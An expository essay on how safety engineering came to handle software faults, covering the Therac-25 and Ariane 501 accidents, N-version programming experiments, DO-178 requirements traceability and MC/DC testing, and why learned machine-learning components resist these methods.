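# How safety engineering came to handle conventional software, and why machine learning is different

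## Random failures, design faults and the three ages of safety

Safety engineering tries to keep machines, vehicles and industrial plants from killing or injuring people. Its older methods were developed for physical parts such as valves, relays and bearings, which break now and then. Computers changed the work because a program doesn't break as a physical part does, and goes wrong only if someone made a mistake in specifying or writing it. From the 1980s engineers dealt with this mainly through rules about how people should write and check safety-critical software. Those rules are hard to apply to machine learning, because a system learns much of its behaviour from examples and nobody writes that behaviour down.

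### Two kinds of failure

A random failure comes at an unpredictable time from a physical cause such as wear, corrosion or heat. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will stick, but an engineer with records from thousands of relays can predict what fraction will stick in a year. A systematic failure comes from a fault in specification, design or construction, and it recurs whenever the conditions that trigger it recur. If a designer picks a relay too small for the current, every relay in that position will burn out under full load. Replacing the part fixes a random failure but not a systematic one, because the replacement has the same fault.

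Hardware can have both random failures and design faults. TÜV's *An introduction to safety-critical software*, a short guide from the testing and consulting company, explains why the balance differs between hardwired and programmed safety systems. Engineers can often find and remove the design errors in a hardwired circuit, so most of the remaining failures come from age and wear. Software doesn't wear out, but it is more complex and abstract, so more of its design errors survive checking. A programmed system still has random failures too, because the chips and power supplies of the computer running the software wear out.

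The usual mathematics of random failure starts from a failure rate, written λ (lambda), which is the chance per hour that a part still in working order will fail. If λ stays constant, the share of surviving parts shrinks by the same proportion every hour. In calculus that is dR/dt = −λR, and the solution for parts that all work at the start is

R(t) = exp(−λt)

where R(t), the reliability, is the probability that a part still works after t hours. The mean time to failure is 1/λ. Take a part with a rate of 1 in 10,000 per hour. Its chance of surviving one hour is 0.9999. Its chance of surviving 1,000 hours is exp(−0.1), or about 0.905, so out of 1,000 such parts roughly 95 will have failed by then. At 10,000 hours, the mean life, exp(−1) gives 0.37, and only a little over a third still work.

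A constant failure rate is an approximation. Parts fail more often when they are new, because some left the factory defective, and when they are old, because they are wearing out. The law fits the long period in between, which is one reason maintenance crews replace parts before that period ends.

Redundancy lets engineers build a very reliable system from fairly ordinary parts. Suppose two channels do the same job, either one is enough, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 100 million, which is about once in 11,400 years of continuous operation. This figure depends on somebody noticing the first failure and repairing it before the second. If nobody checks the pair for 1,000 hours, each channel has a 9.5 per cent chance of having failed by the end, and the chance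 that both have failed is about 1 in 110. With hourly checks and prompt repair, the risk over the same 1,000 hours is about 1 in 100,000.

Now suppose both channels run the same program, and it contains a fault that a rare combination of inputs triggers in 1 hour out of 100,000. Both channels receive the same inputs, so both fail at the same moment. The pair's failure rate is then 1 in 100,000 plus 1 in 100 million, or about 1 in 100,000, which is a thousand times worse than the calculation for independent channels. In a fleet of 1,000 such machines running day and night, one would fail this way about every four days. The second channel is still worth having because it deals with nearly all the random failures, but it gives no protection against the shared fault. A third channel would cut the random part of the rate to 1 in a trillion, but it would not protect against the shared fault either.

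The "1 hour in 100,000" also differs from a wear rate because it measures how often the triggering inputs occur. If the machine is moved somewhere those inputs are common, the rate will be much higher, even with the same program. Hardware safety can depend on surroundings too. In TÜV's example, a failure that closes a valve may be safe in one plant but cause a disastrous build-up of pressure in another. A component's safe record in one job is therefore only weak evidence that it will be safe in the next.

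### The three ages of safety

The mathematics of how parts break belongs largely to what historians of safety call the technical age, when people treated accidents mainly as failures of technology. In 1993 the psychologist James Reason proposed three successive ages: a technical age, a human error age and a sociotechnical age, the last concerned with how people, organizations and machines interact. Andrew Hale and Jan Hovden's 1998 chapter "Management and culture: the third age of safety" gives a similar sequence of technology, human factors and safety management.

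The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel did much to spread the scheme. *Right Flight*, Darby's (2014) review of Hollnagel's book *Safety-I and Safety-II*, reports that Hollnagel dates the first age from the late eighteenth century until some years after the Second World War. Safety work in that age meant guarding machinery, preventing explosions and keeping structures standing. In a timeline that credits Hale and Hovden, Hollnagel (2010) marks the age with the start of the Industrial Revolution in 1769, the American Railroad Safety Appliance Act of 1893 and the introduction of fault tree analysis in 1961. A fault tree is a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of component failures that could cause it.

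On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, despite its safety equipment and the risk assessments behind it. The presidential commission that investigated found "people-related problems and not equipment problems", according to ARPANSA, Australia's radiation safety regulator. Safety work then focused on operators, including their training, the layout of control rooms and the wording of procedures. This second age was short. In 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up after launch and a reactor at Chernobyl exploded, and investigators of both accidents looked beyond the operators to the organizations around them. The third age focused on management and what the nuclear industry began to call safety culture.

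Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, had already set out the thinking behind that last change. Reason separated active failures, the slips and violations of pilots or control-room staff, from latent failures, which are earlier decisions that do no damage until local events trigger it. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open, the crew were overworked, short-handed and under pressure from management to keep to the timetable. Reason thought that many dangerous technologies were by then largely protected against any single failure, and that more "engineering fixes" would not solve the remaining problems. Reason did list designers among those who create latent failures, along with managers, regulators and maintenance staff. A software fault that has no effect for years until a particular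 input triggers it fits the definition well.

The dates of the three ages are approximate. Hollnagel credits the 1977 collision of two Boeing 747s on the runway at Tenerife with helping to end the second age, but it happened two years before Three Mile Island, the accident that is supposed to have begun that age. The Australian Institute of Health and Safety's *Global Concept* (2019), a decade-by-decade history by Sidney Dekker, puts research on "accident-prone" workers in the 1920s and the beginnings of human factors in the 1940s, both of which fall in the technical age if Three Mile Island ended it. Reason, and Hale and Hovden, treated their ages as overlapping, and the stricter chronology comes more from later retellings. Dien, Dechy and Guillaume (2012), in *Accident investigation*, compare the approaches to the skins of an onion, all of which an investigator needs, with the technical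 one at the core, human factors around it and organizational analysis outermost.

The three ages record what safety work attended to, not what caused accidents. EUROCONTROL's *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (2022), a white paper from the European air traffic organization, describes the change as a shift in the focus of attention. Hardware failed in both of the accidents that supposedly moved safety beyond hardware. At Three Mile Island a relief valve stuck open before the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. *Challenger* was lost because a rubber seal in a booster rocket failed in the cold. Workers were also blamed for accidents well inside the technical age. In the 1930s the insurance man H. W. Heinrich attributed 88 per cent of industrial accidents to their unsafe acts, a figure that, as the Australian Institute of Health and Safety history notes, later work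 has repeatedly shown to be false.

Reason cites a review by the American nuclear industry's own institute of 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984, which identified 387 root causes. Problems of human performance made up 52 per cent, design deficiencies 33 per cent and manufacturing deficiencies 7 per cent. Reason argued that the study of operator error was missing most of the trouble, because operators had started only about 8 per cent of it. But design also accounted for a third of the causes at the height of the human factors age, when attention was on people. This is limited evidence, since what an analyst records as a root cause also depends on what the analyst was looking for.

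Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, makes a more basic objection. In *Safety III* (2020), Leveson argues that Hollnagel's picture of traditional safety work comes from workplace safety, which aims to prevent injuries to employees on the job, and does not fit the safety of engineered products. By Leveson's account, the two fields separated around the 1930s. American safety standards of 1914 already called for engineers to define the hazards first and then design them out, and from the 1950s the aerospace and defence industries had a discipline, System Safety, for doing this with whole systems. Leveson is criticising Hollnagel's "Safety-I" more than the three ages, but the objection also applies to the ages, because design remained the main subject for people who design aircraft or weapons. The ages describe what accident investigators and safety managers talked about fairly well, but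 are a poor guide to what design engineers were doing.

Several writers have since proposed a fourth age. Dien and colleagues mention one, put forward in 1998, that concerns relations between organizations. ARPANSA describes a "systems" age that began with the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. *Progress towards the prediction of adaptation in the safety of UK air traffic control* describes an "adaptive" age, which concerns how organizations stay safe by adjusting. None of the three returns to the machine as the main source of trouble.

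### Requirements, traceability and learned components

A second copy of a program does not help against its faults, so engineers have to keep the faults out or find them before the program goes into service. They start with requirements, which are written statements of what the system must do. An invented example is "When the pressure in a vessel passes 10 bar, the relief valve shall open within half a second." High-level requirements specify what the software must do, and low-level requirements add enough detail for a programmer to write code directly from them. TÜV advises settling all the safety requirements before design begins, because omissions cost more to fix the later they are found, and because large changes to software are a major source of new errors.

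People can design the wrong system, or they can design the right system wrongly, a distinction the Australian Institute of Health and Safety history takes from System Safety. For example, if half a second is too slow for that vessel, it will burst even with perfect code.

Traceability is the set of recorded links, in both directions, between system requirements, software requirements, code and tests. An inspector can follow the links downward to check that the relief-valve requirement has code that implements it and a test that checks it. The inspector can also follow them upward from a piece of code, and should find a requirement that explains why the code is there. Code that is not linked to any requirement is suspect because it may do something nobody asked for. The main software standards in aviation and general industry rely heavily on these links.

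A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour engineers set by fitting a model to data. Take the job of spotting pedestrians in a camera image. Nobody knows how to write a requirement that defines a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Engineers collect training data instead, in this case a large number of images with a label on each to show where the people are. They choose a model, which is a formula containing many adjustable numbers called weights (a neural network can have millions of them, or billions). Then a training program runs through the examples, compares the model's output with the label and nudges the weights to make the error smaller. In symbols, it looks for the weights w that minimize

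(1/n) Σ L(f_w(x_i), y_i)

where x_i is the i-th of n images, y_i its label, f_w(x_i) the model's output and L a measure of how wrong that output is. When the error is low enough, the engineers can freeze the model. The weights stop changing and every copy of the product carries the same numbers. A model that goes on learning in service is a harder case, because after a while the thing in use is no longer the thing the inspectors approved.

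A machine learning model with frozen weights does not wear out, and it will normally give the same answer for the same image, so its failures are systematic by the definitions above. If it misses a person in an unusual coat today, it will miss the same view tomorrow, and so will every other copy in the fleet. Running two copies side by side therefore guards against these failures no better than running two copies of a faulty program. The redundancy arithmetic applies to learned components just as it does to ordinary software.

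Faults are harder to trace in a machine-learning model than in conventional code. With conventional code, an engineer can follow a wrong output to the lines that produced it, and from there to a mistaken or missing requirement. An engineer cannot trace a fault through a model's weights in this way, because in general no single weight corresponds to any requirement. The cause of the missed pedestrian may be a kind of coat absent from the training data, a batch of bad labels, or a model too simple for the task, and the engineer usually cannot tell which by reading the weights.

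People still choose the data, the form of the model and the measure of error, write the training program, and set requirements for the vehicle as a whole. But they do not write the rule that turns an image into the answer "pedestrian", and traceability was designed to check rules that a person has written and that can be inspected.

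## Software enters safety-critical systems, 1970s to 1996

During the 1970s, manufacturers began using computers to control equipment that could kill people. Safety engineers knew how to estimate how often physical parts break, but software has none. The makers of the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine left its software out of their failure estimates. The designers of the Ariane 5 rocket treated any computer error as a random hardware failure and relied on a spare computer to take over.

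### The Therac-25

In late 1982, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, began selling the Therac-25, a machine that treated tumours with an electron beam. For shallow tumours, magnets spread the beam over the treatment area and the electrons went straight into the patient. For deeper tumours, a far stronger beam struck a metal target, which converted it into X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each type of treatment. The stronger beam was extremely dangerous if the target was not in place.

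AECL's earlier Therac-6 and Therac-20, made with a French partner, were older machines with a computer added for convenience. The Therac-20 kept independent circuits that monitored the spreading of the beam, and mechanical interlocks that physically blocked dangerous actions. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) explains that AECL decided not to duplicate all of this hardware on the Therac-25 and gave much of the job to software. One programmer wrote that software over several years, starting from Therac-6 code that dated to 1972.

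In March 1983 AECL's analysts drew a fault tree for the Therac-25. They wrote that testing had reduced programming errors and that "any residual software errors are not included in the analysis". They assumed that software "does not degrade due to wear, fatigue, or reproduction process", and that errors in running it came from faulty hardware or from random disturbances such as alpha particles and electromagnetic noise. The tree's boxes for the computer therefore covered only its hardware. The analysts gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ and "Computer selects wrong mode" 4 × 10⁻⁹, without justifying either number. If the figure for the wrong mode was an hourly rate, the eleven machines that AECL installed, running day and night, would have made that error about once in 2,600 years.

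Software does not wear out, so anything a program does wrong must come from its design, which is a good reason to examine the design closely. AECL's analysts instead left the program out of their safety analysis on the grounds that software does not wear out.

Six patients received massive radiation overdoses in under twenty months. A normal single dose is about 200 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation).

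| Date | Place | Estimated dose, rads | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer that November |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | No figure, but well below the 1987 dose | Survived, after skin grafts |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died five months later |
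| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 when AECL reproduced the fault | Died three weeks later |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April, already terminally ill |

After the Hamilton overdose, AECL's engineers first suspected a faulty part, one of the small switches that sensed the turntable's position, but could not reproduce the failure. They redesigned the sensing so that the failure of any one switch would be harmless, and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved "by at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. Yakima's machine received the change in September 1985. When a patient there developed striped burns that winter, the staff didn't believe the machine was responsible, and their physicist later cited AECL's figure as one reason. Nobody ever established what caused the 1985 overdoses at Marietta, Hamilton and Yakima, though Leveson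 and Turner think software probably caused the one at Hamilton.

Fritz Hager, the hospital physicist at Tyler, found the first software fault. On both occasions there the operator had typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, moved the cursor up, changed it to "e" for electron and turned on the beam, and the machine had stopped with the message "Malfunction 54". Hager and the operator repeated the keystrokes until they could produce the message at will, and found that it depended on typing fast. Programmers call such a fault a race condition, because the result depends on the relative timing of tasks that run at the same time. From AECL's description of the code, the sequence went like this:

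1. The operator enters the prescription, with "x" for the mode, and reaches the command line at the bottom of the screen. The keyboard task stores a two-byte code for mode and energy, and sets a flag to show that data entry is complete.
2. The data-entry task reads one of the two bytes and loads the beam settings for X-rays. It then starts to set the bending magnets, which takes about 8 seconds.
3. The operator goes back up, changes "x" to "e" and returns to the command line within those 8 seconds. The stored code now stands for electrons.
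4. The magnet routine looks for edits while it waits, but only while a particular marker is on. A fault in the code turns the marker off after the first of several waits, so the routine misses the change.
5. The data-entry task checks the completion flag. The flag records only that the cursor has been to the command line, not that editing has finished. The task moves the machine on to its next phase, and never reloads the beam settings.
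6. A separate task reads the other byte and moves the turntable to the position for electrons.

The patient then received a beam at X-ray settings with neither the target nor the spreading magnets to weaken it. The radiation saturated the machine's dose detectors, so they gave a low reading. In the March accident the screen showed 6 units delivered out of 202, and the operator pressed the key to proceed.

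The fault in the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, occurred only when the operator typed quickly. The machine had treated more than 500 patients in two years before it did serious harm. An engineer from AECL, the manufacturer, could not reproduce the error until Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, explained how quickly to type. As a temporary remedy, AECL wrote to hospitals telling them to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and fix the switch open with electrical tape.

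The second Yakima accident came from a different fault. The program checked the turntable's position only when a one-byte variable was not zero. It added 1 to this variable on every pass through a set-up routine that ran several hundred times per treatment. A byte cannot hold a number above 255, so on every 256th pass the variable rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press "set" at that moment, and the beam came on with the turntable in the wrong place.

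The fault behind the Tyler deaths was also in the Therac-20. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that fuses and breakers on the Therac-20 tripped whenever a new class of students arrived, sometimes three times a week. He traced this to the students' odd ways of editing the screen, which set off the same bug. The bug was only a nuisance because the Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. The Therac-20 and Therac-25 provide something close to a controlled comparison, since they shared a fault but differed in their interlocks.

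AECL's final corrections in 1987 included a hardware circuit that stopped the beam after a single excessive pulse, and an independent turntable sensor, which a consultant to the Hamilton clinic had recommended in September 1985. Ed Miller of the US Food and Drug Administration wrote afterwards that the agency could not be certain it had found every software problem, but was confident that the new hardware and software safety features would together prevent a catastrophe. In *The Therac-25* (2017), Leveson observed that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

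### Ariane 5 flight 501

The uncrewed Ariane 5 launcher first flew on 4 June 1996. About 37 seconds into the launch sequence, it swerved, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the two inertial reference units, which measured the rocket's attitude and movement. One unit was active and the other was on standby. Both had the same hardware and ran the same software, most of it from the Ariane 4.

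Part of that software aligned the unit before launch by working out which way was down and which way was north. It served no purpose after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On earlier Arianes, this let controllers stop a countdown in its last seconds and restart it without a new alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. They had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it, and the Board presumed that the engineers kept it because they were reluctant to change software that worked.

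The alignment routine calculated a number related to horizontal velocity, stored it in a 64-bit floating-point format and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number went out of range and the conversion caused an error. Engineers had earlier identified seven variables that might cause such an error, and had protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to keep the processor's workload within a target of 80 per cent, reasoning that these were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The Board found no sign that anyone had checked this reasoning against data on the rocket's path.

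The specification required a unit to respond to any such error by reporting it, storing the details and shutting down its processor, and the active unit did so. The main computer could not switch to the backup, because the backup had shut down for the same reason during the previous 72-millisecond data cycle. The active unit was now sending a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer interpreted as flight data, and it swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket turned to an angle of more than 20 degrees to the airflow, which tore the boosters away and set off the self-destruct system.

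The Inquiry Board blamed a culture "of only addressing random hardware failures". Shutting down a processor that fails at random is sensible because the spare is almost certainly healthy, but here both units had the same design fault. Under this rule, a wrong number in an unneeded routine shut down both units, although nothing was physically wrong with them and they could have kept supplying their best estimates of the rocket's attitude.

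The Board also criticised the assumption that software is correct until someone shows it to be at fault. It recommended that engineers instead presume software faulty until the best current methods show that it is correct.

### Independently written versions

Because identical programs share every fault, one remedy is to have separate teams write different programs for the same job and let the programs vote. Computer scientists, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis and colleagues at UCLA, developed this idea from the late 1970s and called it N-version programming, where N is the number of programs. The Airbus A310 used two different programs to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish railways used two to control signals around Gothenburg, which turned red if the programs disagreed. The case for very high reliability depended on the programs failing independently. If they did, and each of three programs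 failed once in 1,000 runs, a majority would be wrong in only about 3 runs in a million.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 acceptance tests. The sets differed so that testing would not remove the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a trusted reference program.

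Individually the programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the inputs. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the failure rates of the N programs, and they fail independently, the chance that none fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N)

and the chance that exactly one fails is

P₁ = P₀ [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p_N/(1 − p_N)]

If the programs fail independently, the chance that two or more fail on the same input is 1 − P₀ − P₁, where P₀ is the chance that none fail and P₁ is the chance that exactly one does. The measured failure rates give about 126 such inputs in a million. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two inputs eight programs failed together. The z-score, which is the distance from the expected count in standard deviations, was 100.5. Anything above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence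 at their 99 per cent level.

Version 8, a program from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs. Version 20, from Irvine, failed on 936, including all 323 of those, so running it as a backup for version 8 would not have prevented any of version 8's failures. If the two programs had failed independently, they would have been expected to both fail on fewer than one input.

About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact mathematics but sometimes gives wrong answers with a computer's limited precision. Others, when testing whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle at the middle point is then 180 degrees, not zero. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

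Avizienis and several former students objected that Knight and Leveson's programs were casually written classroom work, too small and too lightly tested to count as proper N-version programming. They said their own experiments, which used stricter methods, had found few shared faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates, and that the programs had to pass the 200 tests to enter the experiment, in addition to the students' own testing. The UCLA study said to contradict them had counted identical faults but had not tested whether programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when their faults look unrelated. Its 64-page specification also dictated algorithms and intermediate results, which left the programmers less room to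 differ.

Knight and Leveson have the stronger case, mainly because a team led by NASA's David Eckhardt repeated the test on 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the assumption that the programs fail independently. One of the critics, John Kelly, belonged to that team. Its report, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, states that hardware failures are independent because they come from physical wear, but that design faults are not necessarily independent. The critics were right that student programs of a few hundred lines are very different from flight software, but Knight and Leveson replied that the critics' own programs were also small student work.

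Combining different versions still reduced failures in the experiment. In the figures that Knight and Leveson give in their reply, a single program failed on average 7 times in 10,000, and a voting group of three failed 0.4 times in 10,000, about 17 times less often. If the versions had failed independently, the group would have failed roughly once in a million, some 40 times less often still. Knight and Leveson advised against relying on the method where lives were at stake if the safety case assumed independence. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify this assumption at the reliability such systems need, so a manufacturer could not establish independence by testing its own versions.

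N-version programming remained rare for decades because writing three programs costs about three times as much as writing one. Language models have now made extra versions cheap, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with generating many programs from one specification. Programs from the same model could easily share mistakes, so the 1986 question of whether versions fail independently applies at least as strongly to them.

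### Software as pure design

Leveson's work on these problems led to the view that software is pure design. A pump with a sound design can still fail because its metal cracks, but a program has no material to crack. The computer running it can break, but the program does only what its instructions specify, whether or not its programmers foresaw the result. The Ariane board took much the same view, calling software "an expression of a highly detailed design" that does not fail as a mechanical system does.

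On this view, reliability and safety are different properties. A reliable program nearly always meets its requirements, while a safe system does not hurt people. The Therac-20 in Chicago was unreliable, with a bug that stopped it several times a week when students were using it, but the bug hurt nobody. Ariane's reference units followed their specification when they shut down, and the rocket was lost. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a property of the system in which software runs, not of the software itself. The Therac-25 and Ariane 5 accidents support them, because in each case engineers had moved code from a machine where it did no harm to one where it was disastrous.

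How much safety depends on reliability varies by machine. A radiotherapy machine can always switch off, so an interlock can make it safe even if its software is unreliable. A rocket in flight cannot stop for repairs, so much of its safety depends on its guidance continuing to work.

Making code match its requirements more closely does not help when the requirements are wrong. Leveson and Turner wrote that most computer-related accidents came from requirements that left something out or mishandled some condition in the environment, and they thought the Therac-25 unusual because its accidents involved coding errors. They gave no count to support this, but Ariane 501 was an accident of the kind they described as most common. The Board praised the completeness and traceability of the programme's documents, but the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the requirements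 for the reference units. The supplier was therefore not required to test against it, and nobody did. The Board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the fault.

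## Standards built on requirements traceability, 1982 to 2011

Civil aviation had rules for software, in a document called DO-178, fourteen years before Ariane 5 exploded. The rules rely on process-based assurance, in which engineers justify trust in a program by how rigorously it was developed and checked, without estimating how often it will fail. Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C*, a guide from a company that sells software testing tools, explains that there is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors, so the industry settled on activities for finding and removing them. A later standard, IEC 61508, covers most other electronic safety equipment and treats design faults in a similar way.

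### How a hazard sets the level

RTCA, an American non-profit organization, published the first DO-178 in 1982. It prescribed particular documents and tests, and a 1985 revision, DO-178A, made the required work depend on how critical the software was. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes DO-178B, published in December 1992, as a complete rewrite. DO-178B lists objectives and leaves developers much freedom in how to meet them. DO-178C, published in December 2011, changed much less, because the American and European committee that wrote it was told to keep it compatible with DO-178B. Aviation authorities recognised DO-178C in 2013. A manufacturer may propose another route to approval, but DO-178 is the usual one.

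One example is software that detects when an aircraft has landed. An airliner slows down on the runway using spoilers, which are panels that rise from the wings and reduce lift, and thrust reversers, which direct the engines' thrust forward. Deploying either in the air could be catastrophic. The software has to keep them locked in flight and release them promptly after touchdown.

Safety engineers begin with the hazard, before anyone has written the software. They work out what would happen to the aircraft if the function failed, including by acting at the wrong time. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, observes that a wrong or unintended action is often more serious than no action. For example, the aircraft may run off the end of the runway if its landing detector misses a landing, but everyone on board may die if the detector reports a landing in mid-flight.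 American regulations sort such failure conditions into five categories. The worst condition the software could cause sets its design assurance level (DAL), which is Level A for the landing detector.

Rushby gives the number of objectives at each level of DO-178B, and Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* gives the numbers for DO-178C:

| DAL | Worst failure condition | Objectives in DO-178B | Objectives in DO-178C |
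|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 66 | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 65 | 69 |
| C | Major | 57 | 62 |
| D | Minor | 28 | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

An objective is a result that the developers have to demonstrate, such as tests covering every high-level requirement. In DO-178B, Level A had only one objective that Level B did not, which was to meet a strict measure of test coverage called MC/DC. Level A still took considerably more work, because more of its objectives had to be met with independence, meaning that somebody other than the developer did the checking. Level D became less demanding in 2011. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's own engineers, lists three objectives on writing low-level requirements and source code that no longer apply to Level D. Developers at Level D still have to show that the finished program meets its high-level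 requirements.

Regulators attach maximum rates to failure conditions, but a DAL implies no failure rate. A catastrophic condition should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour), and the limits for hazardous and major conditions are 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵. Rushby explains the origin of the catastrophic limit. Suppose an aircraft type has 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in all. If each aircraft has 10 systems, each with 10 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, there are 100 such conditions. At 10⁻⁹ per hour for each, the expected number of catastrophes over the fleet's life is 100 × 10⁷ × 10⁻⁹, or one. Manufacturers now build thousands of some types and airlines fly each aircraft more, but regulators have kept the limit.

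The figure of one in a billion applies to spoilers deploying in flight from any cause. Safety engineers can estimate how often random failures of sensors, wiring and chips would cause that, and they put those numbers in a fault tree, but they put in no number for the program. The failure rate printed next to each DAL in the table in Rapita's guidance is also for the failure condition, not the software. AECL's analysts likewise left software errors out of the Therac-25's fault tree, and they put nothing in their place. DO-178 gives the developers of the landing detector 71 objectives to meet in place of a failure rate for the software, though whether meeting them makes failures rare enough is disputed.

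### From a requirement to a line of code

An invented landing detector might have this chain of documents:

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| System requirement | The spoilers and thrust reversers shall deploy only after the aircraft has landed. |
| High-level requirement | The software shall report a landing when the aircraft's weight is on its wheels and either its airspeed is low or its wheels are spinning. |
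| Low-level requirement | Set `landed` to true if `weight_on_wheels` is true and at least one of `low_airspeed` and `wheel_spin` is true. Otherwise set it to false. |
| Code | `landed = weight_on_wheels AND (low_airspeed OR wheel_spin)` |

Other low-level requirements define the three inputs. In this example `low_airspeed` is true below 80 knots, and `wheel_spin` is true when the main wheels turn as fast as they would at 40 knots on the ground. `weight_on_wheels` is true when switches on both main landing gear legs have stayed closed for 0.2 seconds. The detector needs a second sign of landing besides weight because a switch could stick closed in flight.

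The developers record a link between each row of the table and the next, and between each requirement and its tests. If the system requirement changes, they can follow the links to every line and test that may have to change too. DO-178C treats these records as a separate product called trace data. According to the FAA, this changed little in practice because inspectors had always followed the links in both directions, although the wording of DO-178B had made this unclear.

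The 0.2 seconds has no source in the system requirement. A programmer added it because switch contacts bounce when the wheels hit the runway. DO-178 calls this a derived requirement, because it adds behaviour beyond what the higher-level requirements specify. An aircraft touching down at 170 knots covers about 17 metres in 0.2 seconds, which could matter to whoever calculates stopping distances, even if it doesn't matter to the programmer. Under DO-178C the developers have to give the reason for each derived requirement and pass both to the engineers responsible for the whole system, including those who assess its safety.

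Independent checking matters most when engineers derive one document from another. Someone who misunderstood the high-level requirement when writing the low-level one will probably misread it again when checking their own work, so at Level A another person does the review. Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests that this protection is limited, because different people tend to make mistakes in the same places.

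The regulator's independence is also limited. Rushby describes how the FAA leaves much of its oversight to engineers it approves but the manufacturers employ. He defends the arrangement on the grounds that these engineers know the system better than an outsider would and that the FAA can put more of them on the job, but they are still checking their employer's work.

### Four tests for the landing detector

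Testers derive both the tests and their expected results from the requirements. They then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code's structure those tests have exercised. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains the coverage measures used in DO-178B, which DO-178C kept.

Software at Level C and above needs statement coverage, which means the tests run every statement at least once. A single test does that for the landing line. Levels A and B also need decision coverage, so the tests must make `landed` true at least once and false at least once. Two tests are enough, one with the aircraft standing on the runway and one with it flying slowly in the air. Both would also pass if the programmer had written only `landed = weight_on_wheels`.

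Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. A condition is a single true-or-false item such as `low_airspeed`, and a decision is the whole expression. The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself while the others stay fixed. A decision with n conditions generally needs at least n + 1 tests, so the landing line needs four. In the names below, T and F give the values of weight, low airspeed and wheel spin in that order:

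| Test | Situation | Expected `landed` |
|---|---|---|
| TTF | Standing still on the ground | True |
| FTF | Flying slowly, wheels still | False |
| TFF | Weight on the wheels, moving fast, wheels not yet spinning | False |
| TFT | Rolling fast along the runway | True |

TTF and FTF differ only in weight but give different results, so weight has an independent effect. Likewise, TTF and TFF show the effect of low airspeed, and TFF and TFT show the effect of wheel spin. If the programmer had left out `wheel_spin` or typed AND instead of OR, at least one of the four tests would fail.

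The four tests don't catch every error. Suppose the programmer leaves out the brackets and writes `weight_on_wheels AND low_airspeed OR wheel_spin`. Most programming languages apply AND before OR, so this line reports a landing whenever the wheels are spinning, as they still are just after take-off. The faulty line gives the expected answer in all four tests, which also satisfy MC/DC for that line. A fifth test with no weight on the wheels, high airspeed and spinning wheels would expose the error. A tester who thought through a normal flight would probably include that test, but MC/DC does not require it. Hayhurst and colleagues point out a similar gap in which some sets of tests cannot distinguish OR from "exclusive or", which is false when both conditions are true.

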